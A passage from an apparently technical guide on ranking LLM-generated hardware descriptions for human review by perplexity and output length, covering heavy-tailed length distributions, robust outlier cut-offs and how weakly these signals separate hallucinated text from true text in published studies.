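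One explanation is snowballing, in which a first mistake leads to more text and more mistakes. Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, gave two older models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, 1,500 yes-or-no questions that were too hard to answer in one step. The models nearly always began with "yes" or "no" and then justified the answer. GPT-4, for example, wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and added that 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. GPT-4 identified 87% of its own false justifications as wrong when they were presented separately, and ChatGPT identified 67%. The models often had the knowledge to avoid these errors, but they had already given an answer.

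Zhao and colleagues found little sign of snowballing in biographies. An unsupported fact made the next fact slightly more likely to be unsupported, with a correlation of about 0.1, but had no significant effect on the facts after that. They also put an error into the first sentence, such as a wrong date of birth, and had the model continue. Of the facts after that sentence, 91.2% had support, compared with 90.8% after the original opening. Biographies with the planted error contained slightly fewer facts, 58.6 on average compared with 60.4, so the error didn't produce more text either.

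However, few other facts in a biography depend on the date of birth. The first sentence of a technical description often states what kind of thing the module is, and much of the rest depends on that. If a model opens by calling an event counter a clock divider, it may go on to invent a division ratio and an output clock. Snowballing could well be more common in technical descriptions, but the biography experiment didn't test errors of this kind.

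Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to what they call facts exhaustion, meaning that a model gives its most certain facts first and then has to use less certain ones. They compared 400 words on one part of a person's life with 200 words on each of two parts. Covering two parts raised the share of supported facts by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points. The length of the preceding text made almost no difference by itself. This is a reason not to demand a fixed length for technical descriptions. A model that has to write 300 words about an eight-line counter will soon run out of things in the file to describe.

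Errors also tend to come late in a text. *From Token Correction to Claim Admission* (2026) examined image captions written by LLaVA-1.5, an older model. Among claims that mentioned objects, 6.7% of those that came first in a caption included a nonexistent object, compared with 19.9% of those that came fourth or later. Position may not explain the whole difference, because only longer captions have a fourth claim, and they may describe busier pictures. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) reports that errors also become more common toward the end of long summaries. If engineers can't check all of a long description, the final sentences are probably a good place to start.

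### A long source is not a long description

A description can be short while the thing it describes is long, and the length of the source may matter more. Liu and colleagues had people evaluate GPT-4's descriptions of Verilog code of different sizes:

| Length of the Verilog code | Accurate descriptions |
|---|---|
| Under 2,048 tokens | About 90% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 tokens | 60–70% |
| Over 4,096 tokens | Lower still |

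The table sorts the descriptions by the length of the input, so these figures are not evidence that long outputs are unreliable. The prompt for high-level descriptions asked for a single sentence of under 100 tokens whatever the size of the code, so a cut-off on output length would have missed most of the difference. The difference could come from the complexity of large modules, the difficulty of using a long prompt, or the need to compress more behavior into one sentence.

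Another result from the same project suggests that output length mattered less. Four Verilog designers judged the descriptions of 200 modules and found 91% of the high-level ones accurate, compared with 88% of the detailed specifications, which were much longer. A three-point difference in a sample of 200 could easily be chance. How GPT-4 produced the texts made a far larger difference. Only 67% were accurate when it described the original code directly instead of first adding comments and writing a specification.

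Source length is easy to record, and the team knows it before the model writes anything. It should have its own column beside output length.

### What the distribution of lengths looks like

Most outputs for a given task have similar lengths, but a few are far longer. In *Analyzing and Modeling LLM Response Lengths with Extreme Value Theory*, Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2025) fitted curves to the word counts of 14,301 GPT-4o answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset, each requiring several facts from Wikipedia. They used temperatures of 0 and 0.7, and asked the questions either directly or with "As previously stated" in front. They also tested three other models on 200 to 600 questions each.

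Of four candidate families, the generalized extreme value distribution fitted best. Statisticians developed it for quantities such as the highest flood of each year. It has a location, below which 37% of the values lie, a scale, which measures spread, and a shape, which determines how the tail behaves. These are the results for direct questions at a temperature of 0.7, with shape written so that a positive value means a heavy tail:

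| Model | Location (words) | Scale (words) | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2 | 14.2 | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 24.2 | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-14B | 38.6 | 25.6 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.4 | 29.8 | 0.14 |

Jiao and colleagues report negative shape parameters and conclude that response lengths have an upper bound, which is a sign error. They fitted the curves with SciPy, a Python library, and under the definition in SciPy's *Generalized Extreme Value Distribution*, a negative shape parameter means there is no upper bound. Several other sources use the opposite sign, according to a note in the SciPy manual.

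The numbers in the paper confirm the mistake. The paper gives a maximum length of 60.8 words for GPT-4o at a temperature of 0.7, which is the location plus the scale divided by 0.41, the formula for the end of a bounded curve. But the longest answer in that condition had 680 words, and 5% of the answers had more than 108.7. With the sign corrected, the fitted curve matches that 5% figure. Lengths in this experiment therefore had a heavy tail, and the practical upper bound on any model's output is the token limit.

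The curve still fitted the longest answers less well than the rest, so Jiao and colleagues used a separate curve for the tail. Its estimated shape was 0.36 when the tail started at the 95th percentile and 0.18 when it started at the 97th, so the estimate is not precise enough to support predictions about extreme lengths. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* found that no single curve fitted its highest NLLs well, because the tail combined different kinds of text. The longest descriptions in a batch may also be hard to fit with one curve if they combine loops, padding and complex modules.

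The typical lengths are more useful in practice. DeepSeek-V3's location was 2.4 times GPT-4o's, so a single length cut-off for a batch containing both models' answers would mostly pick out DeepSeek-V3's. Adding "As previously stated" to the prompt lowered GPT-4o's location by more than a word and its scale by 11% to 12%. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the location by only about half a word. A different template for describing components is likely to shift the distribution much more than those three added words did.

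### Comparing length with an expected length

*Can LLMs Write Correct TLA+ Specifications?* (Bisharat, Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 open-weight models on filling in missing parts of existing specifications in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems behave. The outputs averaged 3.46 times the expected length when the second half was missing and 2.24 times when the middle was missing. Averages for individual models ranged from almost zero to 9.84 times the expected length.

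A length ratio close to 1 did not guarantee good output. Llama 3.3 70B wrote 1.16 times the right length for second halves and 1.03 times for middles, but only 2 and 6 of its 26 specifications passed a syntax check. QwQ, a reasoning model, wrote nearly eight times too much, yet 9 and 10 passed, the best results of any model on these tasks. All of these QwQ outputs included its reasoning, which probably explains much of the excess length. The ratios may not carry over to prose because these were formal specifications, but leaked reasoning would also lengthen a description.

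*Towards Robust Instruction Tuning on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) also used an expected length to filter out overlong rewritten instructions. When the researchers removed the filter, models trained on the resulting data scored between 0.07 and 1.17 points lower on average across nine tasks. The filter helped a little there, but the experiment didn't measure how many of the discarded texts contained hallucinations.

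For technical descriptions, the team should at least compare lengths only within one prompt type and one writing model. It can also compare each description with an expected length estimated from the source, such as the median for modules with a similar number of ports. For example, the median might be 90 tokens for modules with four to six ports and 300 tokens for modules with 40 to 60. A 280-token description of a five-port counter would then be 3.1 times as long as expected, while a 330-token description of a 50-port bus controller would be only 1.1 times as long. Ranking by this ratio instead of raw length would lead the engineer to check the counter before the controller.

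The median is only a guide, because if the model pads every description, padded text will look normal. The ratio also removes most of the effect of source size, and in Liu and colleagues' evaluation, accuracy was much lower for larger sources. A long module may therefore deserve a check even if its description is of ordinary length, so the team should keep source length as a separate reason to check.

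## Reading the right tail and choosing a cut-off

The average for a batch can look normal even when a few descriptions are far from it. Suppose 4,950 of 5,000 descriptions have a mean NLL of 0.5 and the other 50 have a mean NLL of 2.0. Those 50 raise the batch average by only 3%, to 0.515, but their perplexity is 7.4, compared with 1.65 for the rest. They form the right tail of the distribution, which contains the largest values, and checking usually starts there.

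The cut-off for calling a description unusual depends on the shape of the distribution. *What are outliers in the data?*, a page in NIST's handbook, leaves the analyst to decide what is abnormal and describes examining the overall shape of the data as an essential first step.

### Skewed, long and heavy tails

A distribution is skewed to the right when its values spread further above the middle than below it. The usual measure, skewness, is 0 for a symmetrical distribution, such as the normal distribution, and positive for a right-skewed one. People loosely call a tail long when some values lie far from the rest.

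*The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, by Nair, Wierman and Zwart, defines a tail as heavy if it is heavier than that of any exponential distribution. In an exponential tail, raising the threshold by a fixed amount always divides the number of values above it by the same factor. That factor shrinks further out in a heavy tail, so extreme values are more likely. The best-known heavy tail is the power law, in which each doubling of the threshold divides the number of values above it by the same factor.

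Suppose that 500 of 5,000 descriptions have more than 200 tokens and 50 have more than 400. Both kinds of tail fit these two numbers, but they differ greatly beyond them:

| Length | Expected number, exponential tail | Expected number, power-law tail |
|---|---|---|
| Over 200 tokens | 500 | 500 |
| Over 400 tokens | 50 | 50 |
| Over 800 tokens | 0.5 | 5 |
| Over 1,600 tokens | Practically 0 | 0.5 |

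A plot can help to tell an exponential tail from a heavy one. For each length, the team plots the share of descriptions that are longer, with the shares on a logarithmic scale. An exponential tail then forms a straight line, and a heavy tail flattens out above it. A power law is straight only if both axes are logarithmic, as *Probability Distributions in Complex Systems* (2007) explains, and other distributions can look straight over part of the range.

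Identifying the exact type of tail is much harder. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2007) tested 24 datasets that might follow power laws and found only one truly convincing case, the frequencies of words in English. The log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed, remained possible for all but one dataset. According to Nair and colleagues, researchers in several sciences have found heavy tails throughout a new field, and more careful analysis has later refuted some of the findings. A team doesn't need to know the type of tail to decide which descriptions to check first. The type matters mainly for predicting the extremes of the next batch or claiming that one model has a heavier tail than another.

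### The tail index

Statisticians describe a tail by choosing a high threshold and looking only at the excesses, the amounts by which values exceed it. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. The share of excesses larger than y is then

> (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ, the tail index, sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and behaves like a power law far out. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), an exponential tail. If ξ is negative, no excess can be larger than σ divided by the size of ξ. With σ = 50 tokens, the index makes this much difference:

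| Excess over the threshold | ξ = −0.2 | ξ = 0 | ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 100 tokens | 7.8% | 13.5% | 23.0% |
| More than 200 tokens | 0.03% | 1.8% | 9.2% |
| More than 400 tokens | 0 | 0.03% | 2.8% |

A distribution with an index of 0 can still have a heavy tail. The log-normal distribution is heavy-tailed under Nair and colleagues' definition, but its index is 0 because its tail eventually thins out faster than any power law.

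### Heavy tails in output length

Output lengths can have heavy tails even when the prompt stays the same. *Scheduling LLM Inference with Uncertainty-Aware Output Length Predictions* (2026) generated 100 responses to each of 1,000 chat prompts. The average skewness was 3.10, and the 99th percentile averaged 10.8 times the median. An exponential distribution fitted the lengths adequately for 10.7% of prompts, and a log-normal distribution for 60.3%. A log-t distribution fitted best, at 93.1%, so even the logarithms of the lengths had more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce.

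The paper derives the heavy tail from the way texts end. If the stop token had the same probability p at every step, the probability of a text running past n tokens would be (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn), which is an exponential tail. But p varies between texts. For example, a model that has opened a bracket in structured data will hardly ever stop before closing it. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), averaging over all the exponential tails gives

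> P(length > n) ≈ ∫ c p^(α−1) e^(−pn) dp = c Γ(α) / n^α

for large n, where c and α are positive constants and Γ is the gamma function. This is a power law with a tail index of 1/α. A heavy tail can therefore arise without any faulty text, as long as enough texts have a very low probability of stopping. Short descriptions in a fixed format may not meet that condition.

In *Robust Length Prediction*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) report milder tails than the chat study did. They had Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B respond repeatedly to the same prompts, and show six representative examples from mathematics, coding and long-text tasks. In each example, the longest response was 2 to 4 times the median length. The difference may come from the tasks or the smaller number of responses, since extreme lengths are easy to miss in a small sample.

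Either result means that a description can be several times longer than usual by chance. If one looks suspiciously long, the team can generate it a few more times with the same prompt. If the new versions are much shorter, the component's complexity probably doesn't explain the original's length. The median summarizes the repeated runs better than the mean, because a single very long run can shift the mean considerably.

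The token limit caps every output's length, so "heavy-tailed" can describe only the distribution of lengths below that limit. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), which graded the severity of errors by 21 models, also used a bounded scale, with only eight levels above zero. It therefore called a model's severity distribution "heavy-tailed" if the distribution declined more slowly than an exponential one over those levels, and 17 of the models met this definition.

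### Perplexity is skewed by construction

Perplexity has a right-skewed distribution even when nothing is wrong with the batch, because it is the exponential of the mean NLL. Suppose the mean NLLs of the descriptions follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The median perplexity is exp(0.5), or 1.65. The central 95% of the NLLs run from 0.108 to 0.892, so the corresponding perplexities run from 1.11 to 2.44. The upper end is 0.79 above the median, and the lower end is 0.54 below it.

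The highest perplexity among 5,000 such descriptions would typically be about 3.4, twice the median. The description with that perplexity would be at the edge of a symmetrical hump in a histogram of mean NLLs, but it might look suspicious in a histogram of perplexities.

Taking the exponential can also make a light tail heavy. Suppose the mean NLL has an exponential tail, so that the share of descriptions above a value v is proportional to e^(−λv). Perplexity is above x exactly when the mean NLL is above ln x, so the share of descriptions with perplexity above x is proportional to e^(−λ ln x) = x^(−λ), a power law with a tail index of 1/λ. If mean NLLs above a threshold exceed it by 0.2 on average, then λ is 5, and the tail index is 0 for NLL but 0.2 for perplexity for the same descriptions.

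It is therefore best to plot mean NLL (log-perplexity) as well as perplexity. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) shows that the log-perplexity of a text written by a model tends towards a typical value as the text gets longer.

Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993), in *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, give an example of the same effect using the blood lead levels of 33 children whose fathers worked at a battery plant. The highest level was 73 micrograms per decilitre, which made it an outlier under a standard rule that set the limit at 66. When they applied the rule to the logarithms of the levels, the limit rose to about 98 and there were no outliers. They warn that a carefully chosen transformation could also hide real outliers, and strongly prefer transformations with a sensible interpretation. Mean NLL has one, since perplexity is calculated from it.

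### Flagging a top percentile

The simplest cut-off is a percentile. A team that can check 300 of 5,000 descriptions flags the 6% with the highest scores. In the normal example, the cut-off would be a mean NLL of 0.81 or a perplexity of 2.25. Both scales give the same 300 descriptions.

This method keeps the workload predictable, but the number of flags doesn't indicate whether a batch has problems. It flags 300 descriptions whether the batch contains nothing unusual or 1,000 garbled descriptions.

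### A robust z-score

Another type of cut-off flags only descriptions that are far from the rest. The best-known version uses the z-score, which subtracts the mean from a value and divides by the standard deviation. Outliers raise both the mean and the standard deviation, so they can stay below the cut-off. In one of Iglewicz and Hoaglin's examples, eight of ten values lie between 2.1 and 2.6 and the others are 8.2 and 8.3. The two large values have z-scores of only 1.87 and 1.91, well under the usual cut-off of 3. No z-score in a sample of ten can exceed 2.85.

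They recommend a modified z-score:

> 0.6745 × (x − median) / MAD

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median distance of the values from their median. The median and the MAD stay bounded even if nearly half of the values are arbitrarily extreme. In a normal distribution the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, so the factor puts the modified score on the same scale as an ordinary z-score. The two large values in the example have modified scores of 25.9 and 26.3.

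Iglewicz and Hoaglin suggest a cut-off of 3.5, based on simulated samples of 10, 20 and 40 normal values. In the normal example above, the median NLL is 0.5 and the MAD is 0.135. The limit is then

> 0.5 + 3.5 × 0.135 / 0.6745 = 1.20

which corresponds to a perplexity of 3.3. About one description in 5,000 would exceed it by chance. If the team applied the same rule directly to the perplexities, the limit would be 2.8 and about 20 descriptions would exceed it, only because of the skew.

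Lower cut-offs produce more false alarms in large batches. A normally distributed value has a 0.135% chance of being three or more standard deviations above the mean. A batch of 100 values has a 12.6% chance of containing at least one that high, and batches of 5,000 will average about seven.

A group of bad descriptions has little effect on the robust limit. Suppose 5% of the batch is garbled and has a mean NLL of 3.0. The mean plus 3.5 standard deviations rises from 1.20 to 2.65, a perplexity of 14, so an ordinary z-score would miss a description with an NLL of 2.0. The robust limit rises only to about 1.26. But the rule fails if more than half of the values are identical, because the MAD is then zero. This could happen with lengths if a model returned the same stock phrase for most components.

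A log scale is usually better for lengths too, but a cut-off of 3.5 would flag too many descriptions if their tail resembled the one in the chat study. Under the log-t distribution that fitted best in that study, about 1% of lengths would exceed the cut-off by chance, or more than 50 in 5,000. A team that wants fewer flags can raise the cut-off after looking at the plot.

The percentile and the robust limit work well together. If only five of the 300 descriptions flagged by the percentile exceed the robust limit, the other 295 are at the upper end of ordinary variation, though they may still contain more errors than average. If 700 descriptions exceed the limit, a whole group has probably gone wrong, and it makes sense to look for a common cause before checking them one by one.

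Whatever caused an error in a flagged description may also have affected descriptions with ordinary scores. Iglewicz and Hoaglin imagine 20 measurements, four of which are wrong because of an incorrect instrument setting. Only one of the four stands out, at 17.64, because the other 19 values are all between 7.3 and 8. Similarly, if an engineer traces a flagged error to an outdated comment copied into a dozen files, the descriptions of all twelve need checking, whatever their scores.

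### Comparing descriptions of similar length

A single limit on mean NLL for the whole batch tends to flag short descriptions, because their averages vary more and their tokens have less context. Kashtan and Kipnis (2023) accounted for length in *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text*, where they looked for sentences that a person had added to or changed in an article written by a model. They calculated each sentence's log-perplexity under GPT-2 and estimated what share of model-written sentences with the same number of tokens had a value at least as high. They treated a small share as evidence of an edit.

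The researchers left out sentences of about ten tokens or fewer because the method was ineffective for them. Sentences of more than 50 tokens were too rare to compare reliably, and the researchers scored only the first 50 tokens of each. They also noticed that the first sentence of a paragraph tended to have a higher perplexity than the ones after it.

For technical descriptions, a team can divide the batch into length groups and calculate a median and MAD for each. For example, 30-token descriptions might have a median NLL of 0.60 and a MAD of 0.20, which gives a limit of 1.64, while 300-token descriptions might have a median of 0.45 and a MAD of 0.08, which gives a limit of 0.87. A mean NLL of 1.0 would be ordinary for a short description but very unusual for a long one. Each group needs enough members, probably at least a hundred, for the MAD to be stable.

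Kashtan and Kipnis then tested whether a document contained more extreme sentences than chance would produce, with a statistic that is sensitive to a few unusual sentences among many. The same approach could reveal one strange sentence in a long description whose average perplexity is ordinary. However, they were trying to detect human edits, and a false sentence written by the model itself may get a much less extreme score.

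### How fragile estimates of tail shape are

Two batches of descriptions with the same average could differ in how extreme their worst descriptions are, and estimating the tail index ξ for each model or prompt might reveal that difference. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (June 2026), Luca Zhou tested this idea on toxic language by checking whether ξ distinguishes models that have the same mean score and the same average over their highest tenth of scores. Four open models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, each completed 30,000 prompts, and a classifier called Detoxify scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1.

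Before the full runs, Zhou fixed five conditions, called gates, that any comparison had to meet:

| Gate | Condition |
|---|---|
| G1 | The means are practically equal: the 95% confidence interval for their difference lies within ±0.10 |
| G2 | The averages of the highest tenth are practically equal, within ±0.20 by the same test |
| G3 | Each side has enough values above the threshold, at least 500 by default |
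| G4 | The generalized Pareto distribution fits the excesses on both sides |
| G5 | Moving the threshold by two percentile points either way changes each ξ by less than 0.05 |

A comparison that passed all five then needed a difference in ξ of more than 0.10 and confidence intervals that did not overlap.

The sample-size gate exposed a false result in the pilot study. Zhou ran Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 prompts, with and without random noise added to its inputs. With the threshold at the 95th percentile, each condition had only 100 values above it (exceedances). The estimated ξ was 0.69 without noise and 0.97 with it, a difference of 0.28, and the generalized Pareto distribution fitted both tails well. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of only 0.009.

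The number of exceedances needed on each side follows from the standard error of ξ. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference Δ at the usual 5% significance level, it is at least

> 15.7 × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

With ξ near 0, detecting a difference of 0.10 in ξ requires about 1,570 exceedances, or 31,400 prompts with the threshold at the 95th percentile. Detecting a difference of 0.20 requires about 393 exceedances. These are minimums, because Zhou's criteria are stricter. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances, those criteria detected a true difference of 0.10 less than half the time and one of 0.15 about 90% of the time.

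A batch of 5,000 descriptions has only 250 exceedances at the 95th percentile, half of what the third gate requires. The smallest difference in ξ that is reliably detectable between two such batches is about 0.25 even when ξ is near 0, and it rises to about 0.35 when ξ is around 0.4.

The fourth gate caught an error caused by the scale. Toxicity scores can't exceed 1, and many of the worst completions scored just below it. On this scale, the estimates of ξ at the 95th percentile were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean extremely heavy tails, but the fit was poor for three of the four models. Zhou then replaced each score s with ln(s/(1 − s)), which has no upper bound. At the 99th percentile, the distribution fitted all four models and the estimates were between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were light. A team that scores descriptions by average token probability instead of NLL could have the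 same problem, because probabilities also lie between 0 and 1.

The fifth gate ruled out a result that depended on a single threshold. Zhou compared the models at the 95th, 96th, 97th, 98th and 99th percentiles. The only pair that differed enough to pass the other tests was Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, at the 97th percentile, with a gap of 0.139. But Qwen's ξ shifted by more than 0.05 when the threshold changed, so the gap was probably noise.

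No pair passed every gate. Five of the six failed the first or second, and the remaining pair differed by 0.095, just under the required 0.10, and had overlapping intervals. These results are strong evidence that a small sample, an unsuitable scale or a convenient threshold can each produce a convincing difference. Because they come from a single usable pair and one dataset, they only weakly support the claim that tail shape never matters. The median NLL, the 95th percentile and the average of the highest tenth are more reliable than ξ for comparing two prompts or two models.

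### A tail made of several kinds of text

Zhou also scored the same completions by mean NLL, using Qwen2.5-3B to compute it for all four models. The averages ranged from 1.59 for Qwen's own completions to 2.13 for Mistral-Nemo's, and the averages for the highest-scoring tenth of each model's completions ranged from 2.14 to 2.86. The estimates of ξ ranged from −0.35 to 0.13, but they have little meaning because the generalized Pareto distribution did not fit any model's tail at any of the three thresholds tested. NLL has no upper bound, so a bound can't explain the poor fit this time.

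The completions suggest an explanation. One, with an NLL of 5.59 (perplexity 268), stated that no details were known about a "block" and then printed an end marker. Another, at 5.50, listed unnatural rules about fonts, punctuation and non-English characters. The football newsletter that turned into JavaScript had an NLL of 4.50 (perplexity 90). According to Zhou, a mixture of such texts dominates the upper tail, so no single heavy-tailed curve describes it. The appendix gives selected examples but doesn't count how many there are of each type, so the exact proportions are unknown.

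*Accelerating System Log Processing by Semi-supervised Learning* (2018), a much older study of technical text, found a similar mixture in the perplexity of system log entries. All types of entry had a peak between 8 and 9, but those labelled as system errors had a second peak around 11.5. The paper attributes the second peak to a rare kind of entry with a very long trace of the function calls that led to the error. The vocabulary and word order of these traces made them hard for the language model to predict.

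In a batch of technical descriptions, a second hump or a long flat stretch in the plot of mean NLL may consist of one type of text, such as pasted code, tables of register addresses or descriptions in the wrong language. Reading 20 or 30 of the highest-scoring descriptions, and as many from around the cut-off, should reveal the common types. A simple text search can then find other examples of each.

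Separating these types before ranking can change which descriptions the engineers check. Suppose 200 of the 300 flagged descriptions contain pasted code, which raises their perplexity whether or not the prose around it is true. If the team moves all descriptions with pasted code to a separate list and reranks the rest, about 200 places open up for ordinary prose that was just below the cut-off. The median and MAD will also be slightly lower, so the team should recalculate the robust limit. It can rank the descriptions with code among themselves or regenerate them with a prompt that forbids code.

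## How well the two signals separate false text from true

Checking the highest-scoring descriptions first helps only if false descriptions tend to score higher than true ones. Experiments on question answering suggest that this tendency exists but is weak. Across 80 combinations of model and question set, Villani and colleagues report a median AUROC of 0.652 for perplexity and 0.562 for length, where 0.5 is chance.

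The invented batch of 5,000 descriptions was based on a better signal than that. If the scores of false and true descriptions follow normal distributions with the same spread, flagging 22.5% of the false ones and 4.6% of the true ones corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.75. The 300 flagged descriptions would contain about 57 false ones instead of 90 at an AUROC of 0.65, and about 35 at 0.56, compared with 24 in a random selection of the same size.

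### Two models and three question sets

*The Illusion of Progress* compared detectors on answers from two instruction-tuned models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Mistral with 7 billion. The questions were 3,610 real Google queries from NQ-Open, 3,842 trivia questions from TriviaQA and 4,150 reading-comprehension questions from SQuAD. Both models were instructed to answer as briefly as possible.

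GPT-4o-mini labeled the answers by comparing each one with a reference answer. To test these labels, three people judged 200 of Mistral's answers. They agreed with 73.6% of GPT-4o-mini's hallucination labels, and it flagged 95.7% of the answers they considered wrong. Its labels are probably more accurate on the full question sets, because the sample favored difficult cases where it disagreed with an older scoring method. Random labeling errors pull an AUROC toward 0.5, so the real separation may be slightly better than reported.

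These are the average AUROCs over the three question sets when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| Score | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.725 | 0.570 |
| Length of the answer (Len) | 0.643 | 0.644 |
| Average length over several sampled answers (Mean-Len) | 0.680 | 0.645 |
| Standard deviation of those lengths (Std-Len) | 0.675 | 0.530 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.760 | 0.712 |

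Semantic entropy takes more computation because it generates several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how evenly they spread over the groups. Mean-Len and Std-Len also need the extra answers, so Len is the only length score that needs just the token count of a single answer.

Perplexity separated false text from true better than length did for Llama, but worse for Mistral. The order was the same when the prompt included five worked examples. Perplexity then scored 0.784 against 0.671 for length with Llama, and 0.635 against 0.693 with Mistral.

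The paper's tables give little support for its conclusion that simple length scores can match or exceed semantic entropy. The length of a single answer had a lower AUROC than semantic entropy in all 12 combinations of model, question set and prompt type. Mean-Len had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in one of the 12 (0.705 versus 0.698).

Refusals may also have made length look like a better signal of hallucination, because the study counted them as hallucinations. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama refused to answer 19% of the NQ-Open questions and 22% of the SQuAD questions. A refusal that explains the model lacks information is longer than a name or a date, so refusals are easy to detect by length. In a batch of technical descriptions, a refusal is useless but not false, and a text search will find it.

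### Labels that favor short answers

Older experiments often labelled answers with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap developed for summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the reference, then combines the fractions of each text's words that belong to that sequence. Answers that scored below 0.3 typically counted as hallucinations.

This method penalizes long answers even when they are correct. A model was asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written and replied with a 12-word sentence that named Jane Austen and gave the year 1813. The reference was "1813". An n-word answer that contains a one-word reference scores 2/(n + 1), so this one scores 0.15, and any such answer of six or more words scores below 0.3. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and counts as correct.

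For Mistral on NQ-Open, ROUGE labeled 7.8% of the answers correct, and GPT-4o-mini labeled 39.0% correct. ROUGE therefore labeled incorrect at least four in five of the answers that GPT-4o-mini labeled correct. Length had an AUROC of 0.934 against the ROUGE labels because those labels depended heavily on length. Its AUROC was 0.634 against the GPT-4o-mini labels.

The same change of labels lowered Mistral's perplexity AUROC on NQ-Open from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper reports this as a drop of 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower figure, but dividing by the original figure gives 31.5%. Neither percentage is very informative, because chance is an AUROC of 0.5, not 0. Perplexity lost about three quarters of its apparent advantage over chance.

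Repeating the sentences in an answer can lower its ROUGE score without making it any less true. When the researchers did this to Mistral's answers on NQ-Open, a detector's AUROC against ROUGE labels rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. This is probably because repetition pushed more correct answers below the cut-off. For example, "In 1813" scores 0.67 against the reference answer "1813", but 0.29 if it appears three times. The labels then depend even more on length, so any detector whose scores are related to length appears to improve.

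High AUROCs from older papers are weak evidence if the labels came from word overlap. A team would have the same problem if it labelled its descriptions by comparing them with short references, such as the comments in the source files.

### Perplexity can run with length or against it

*The Illusion of Progress* found a correlation between perplexity and answer length of 0.841 for Llama and −0.423 for Mistral. Llama's longer answers tended to have higher perplexity, so the two signals largely flagged the same answers. For Mistral, ranking answers from highest to lowest perplexity tended to put long answers lower, even though wrong answers were usually longer.

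Mistral's 0.570 may not mean that its wrong answers had higher perplexity. The study's tables contain 216 AUROCs across both prompt types and both kinds of label. None is below 0.5, although 12 lie between 0.500 and 0.520, and signals that weak should fall below 0.5 about as often as above it. The researchers may have counted each score in whichever direction worked better. If they did, some of Mistral's results could reflect wrong answers with unusually low perplexity, and a team flagging high perplexity would tend to flag correct answers instead of wrong ones.

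Mistral's result on SQuAD is also uncertain. The paper doesn't name the detector used in its repetition test, but before any repetition, that detector's scores on NQ-Open and TriviaQA are identical to perplexity's. On SQuAD, the detector starts at 0.842, whereas the main table gives perplexity 0.516 against the same kind of labels, so one of the two numbers may be a mistake.

Ranking descriptions by perplexity within groups of similar length avoids most of the confusion between perplexity and length. A team still needs some descriptions already checked for accuracy to see whether false ones tend to have higher or lower perplexity, and therefore which end of the ranking to review.

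### Eighty combinations of model and question set

Villani and colleagues tested ten models on eight question sets. Six of the models were open-weight, with 1 to 13 billion parameters, and the other four were OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and three sizes of GPT-4.1. Each model gave up to 500 answers per question set. Another language model labelled the answers by comparing them with references. The median share of hallucinations was 27%.

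The table gives the median perplexity AUROC over the ten models for each question set, along with the lowest and highest values.

| Question set | Task | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP | Simple arithmetic problems | 0.70 | 0.52–0.78 |
| TriviaQA | Trivia | 0.70 | 0.62–0.77 |
| GSM8K | Longer school mathematics problems | 0.65 | 0.50–0.76 |
| SQuAD | Questions about Wikipedia passages | 0.65 | 0.55–0.76 |
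| CoQA | Conversations about a passage | 0.65 | 0.55–0.70 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical questions | 0.63 | 0.56–0.70 |
| DROP | Counting and arithmetic about a passage | 0.61 | 0.60–0.70 |
| NQ-Open | Google queries, without a passage | 0.57 | 0.50–0.72 |

Of the datasets, BioASQ has the vocabulary closest to that of technical writing, and perplexity separated false text from true slightly less well there than it usually did. The datasets that include a passage resemble a description written with the source file in the prompt, and perplexity did no better on them than on the others.

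The variation within each row is larger than the differences between most rows. Results for a single model can also change between studies. The same version of Mistral, with five worked examples in the prompt both times, had these perplexity AUROCs:

| Question set | *The Illusion of Progress* | Villani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.632 | 0.504 |
| SQuAD | 0.636 | 0.640 |
| TriviaQA | 0.637 | 0.722 |

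The two studies used different judges, prompts and question samples, so an AUROC from one setting is only a rough guide to another, even for the same model.

The perplexity figures may measure a closely related quantity instead. In the detailed tables, perplexity and average entropy have identical AUROCs to three decimal places for every model and question set. The paper gives different formulas for the two, so their AUROCs should rarely match this closely. The researchers may have calculated perplexity from the average entropy, which would produce the same ranking and therefore the same AUROCs.

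Sampling several answers improved detection very little in this experiment. Three variants of a method that compares the meanings of ten answers had median AUROCs of 0.647 to 0.651, and a method that compares embeddings, numerical representations of meaning, reached 0.665. For a large batch, a score that needs no extra generations seems worth using, even though it separates false text from true only weakly.

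### Adding the most uncertain token

Villani and colleagues' own detector, the Calibrated Entropy Score, uses the largest token entropy in an answer, which marks the model's least certain step, as well as the average. The score is

> √( F₀(average entropy) × F₀(maximum entropy) )

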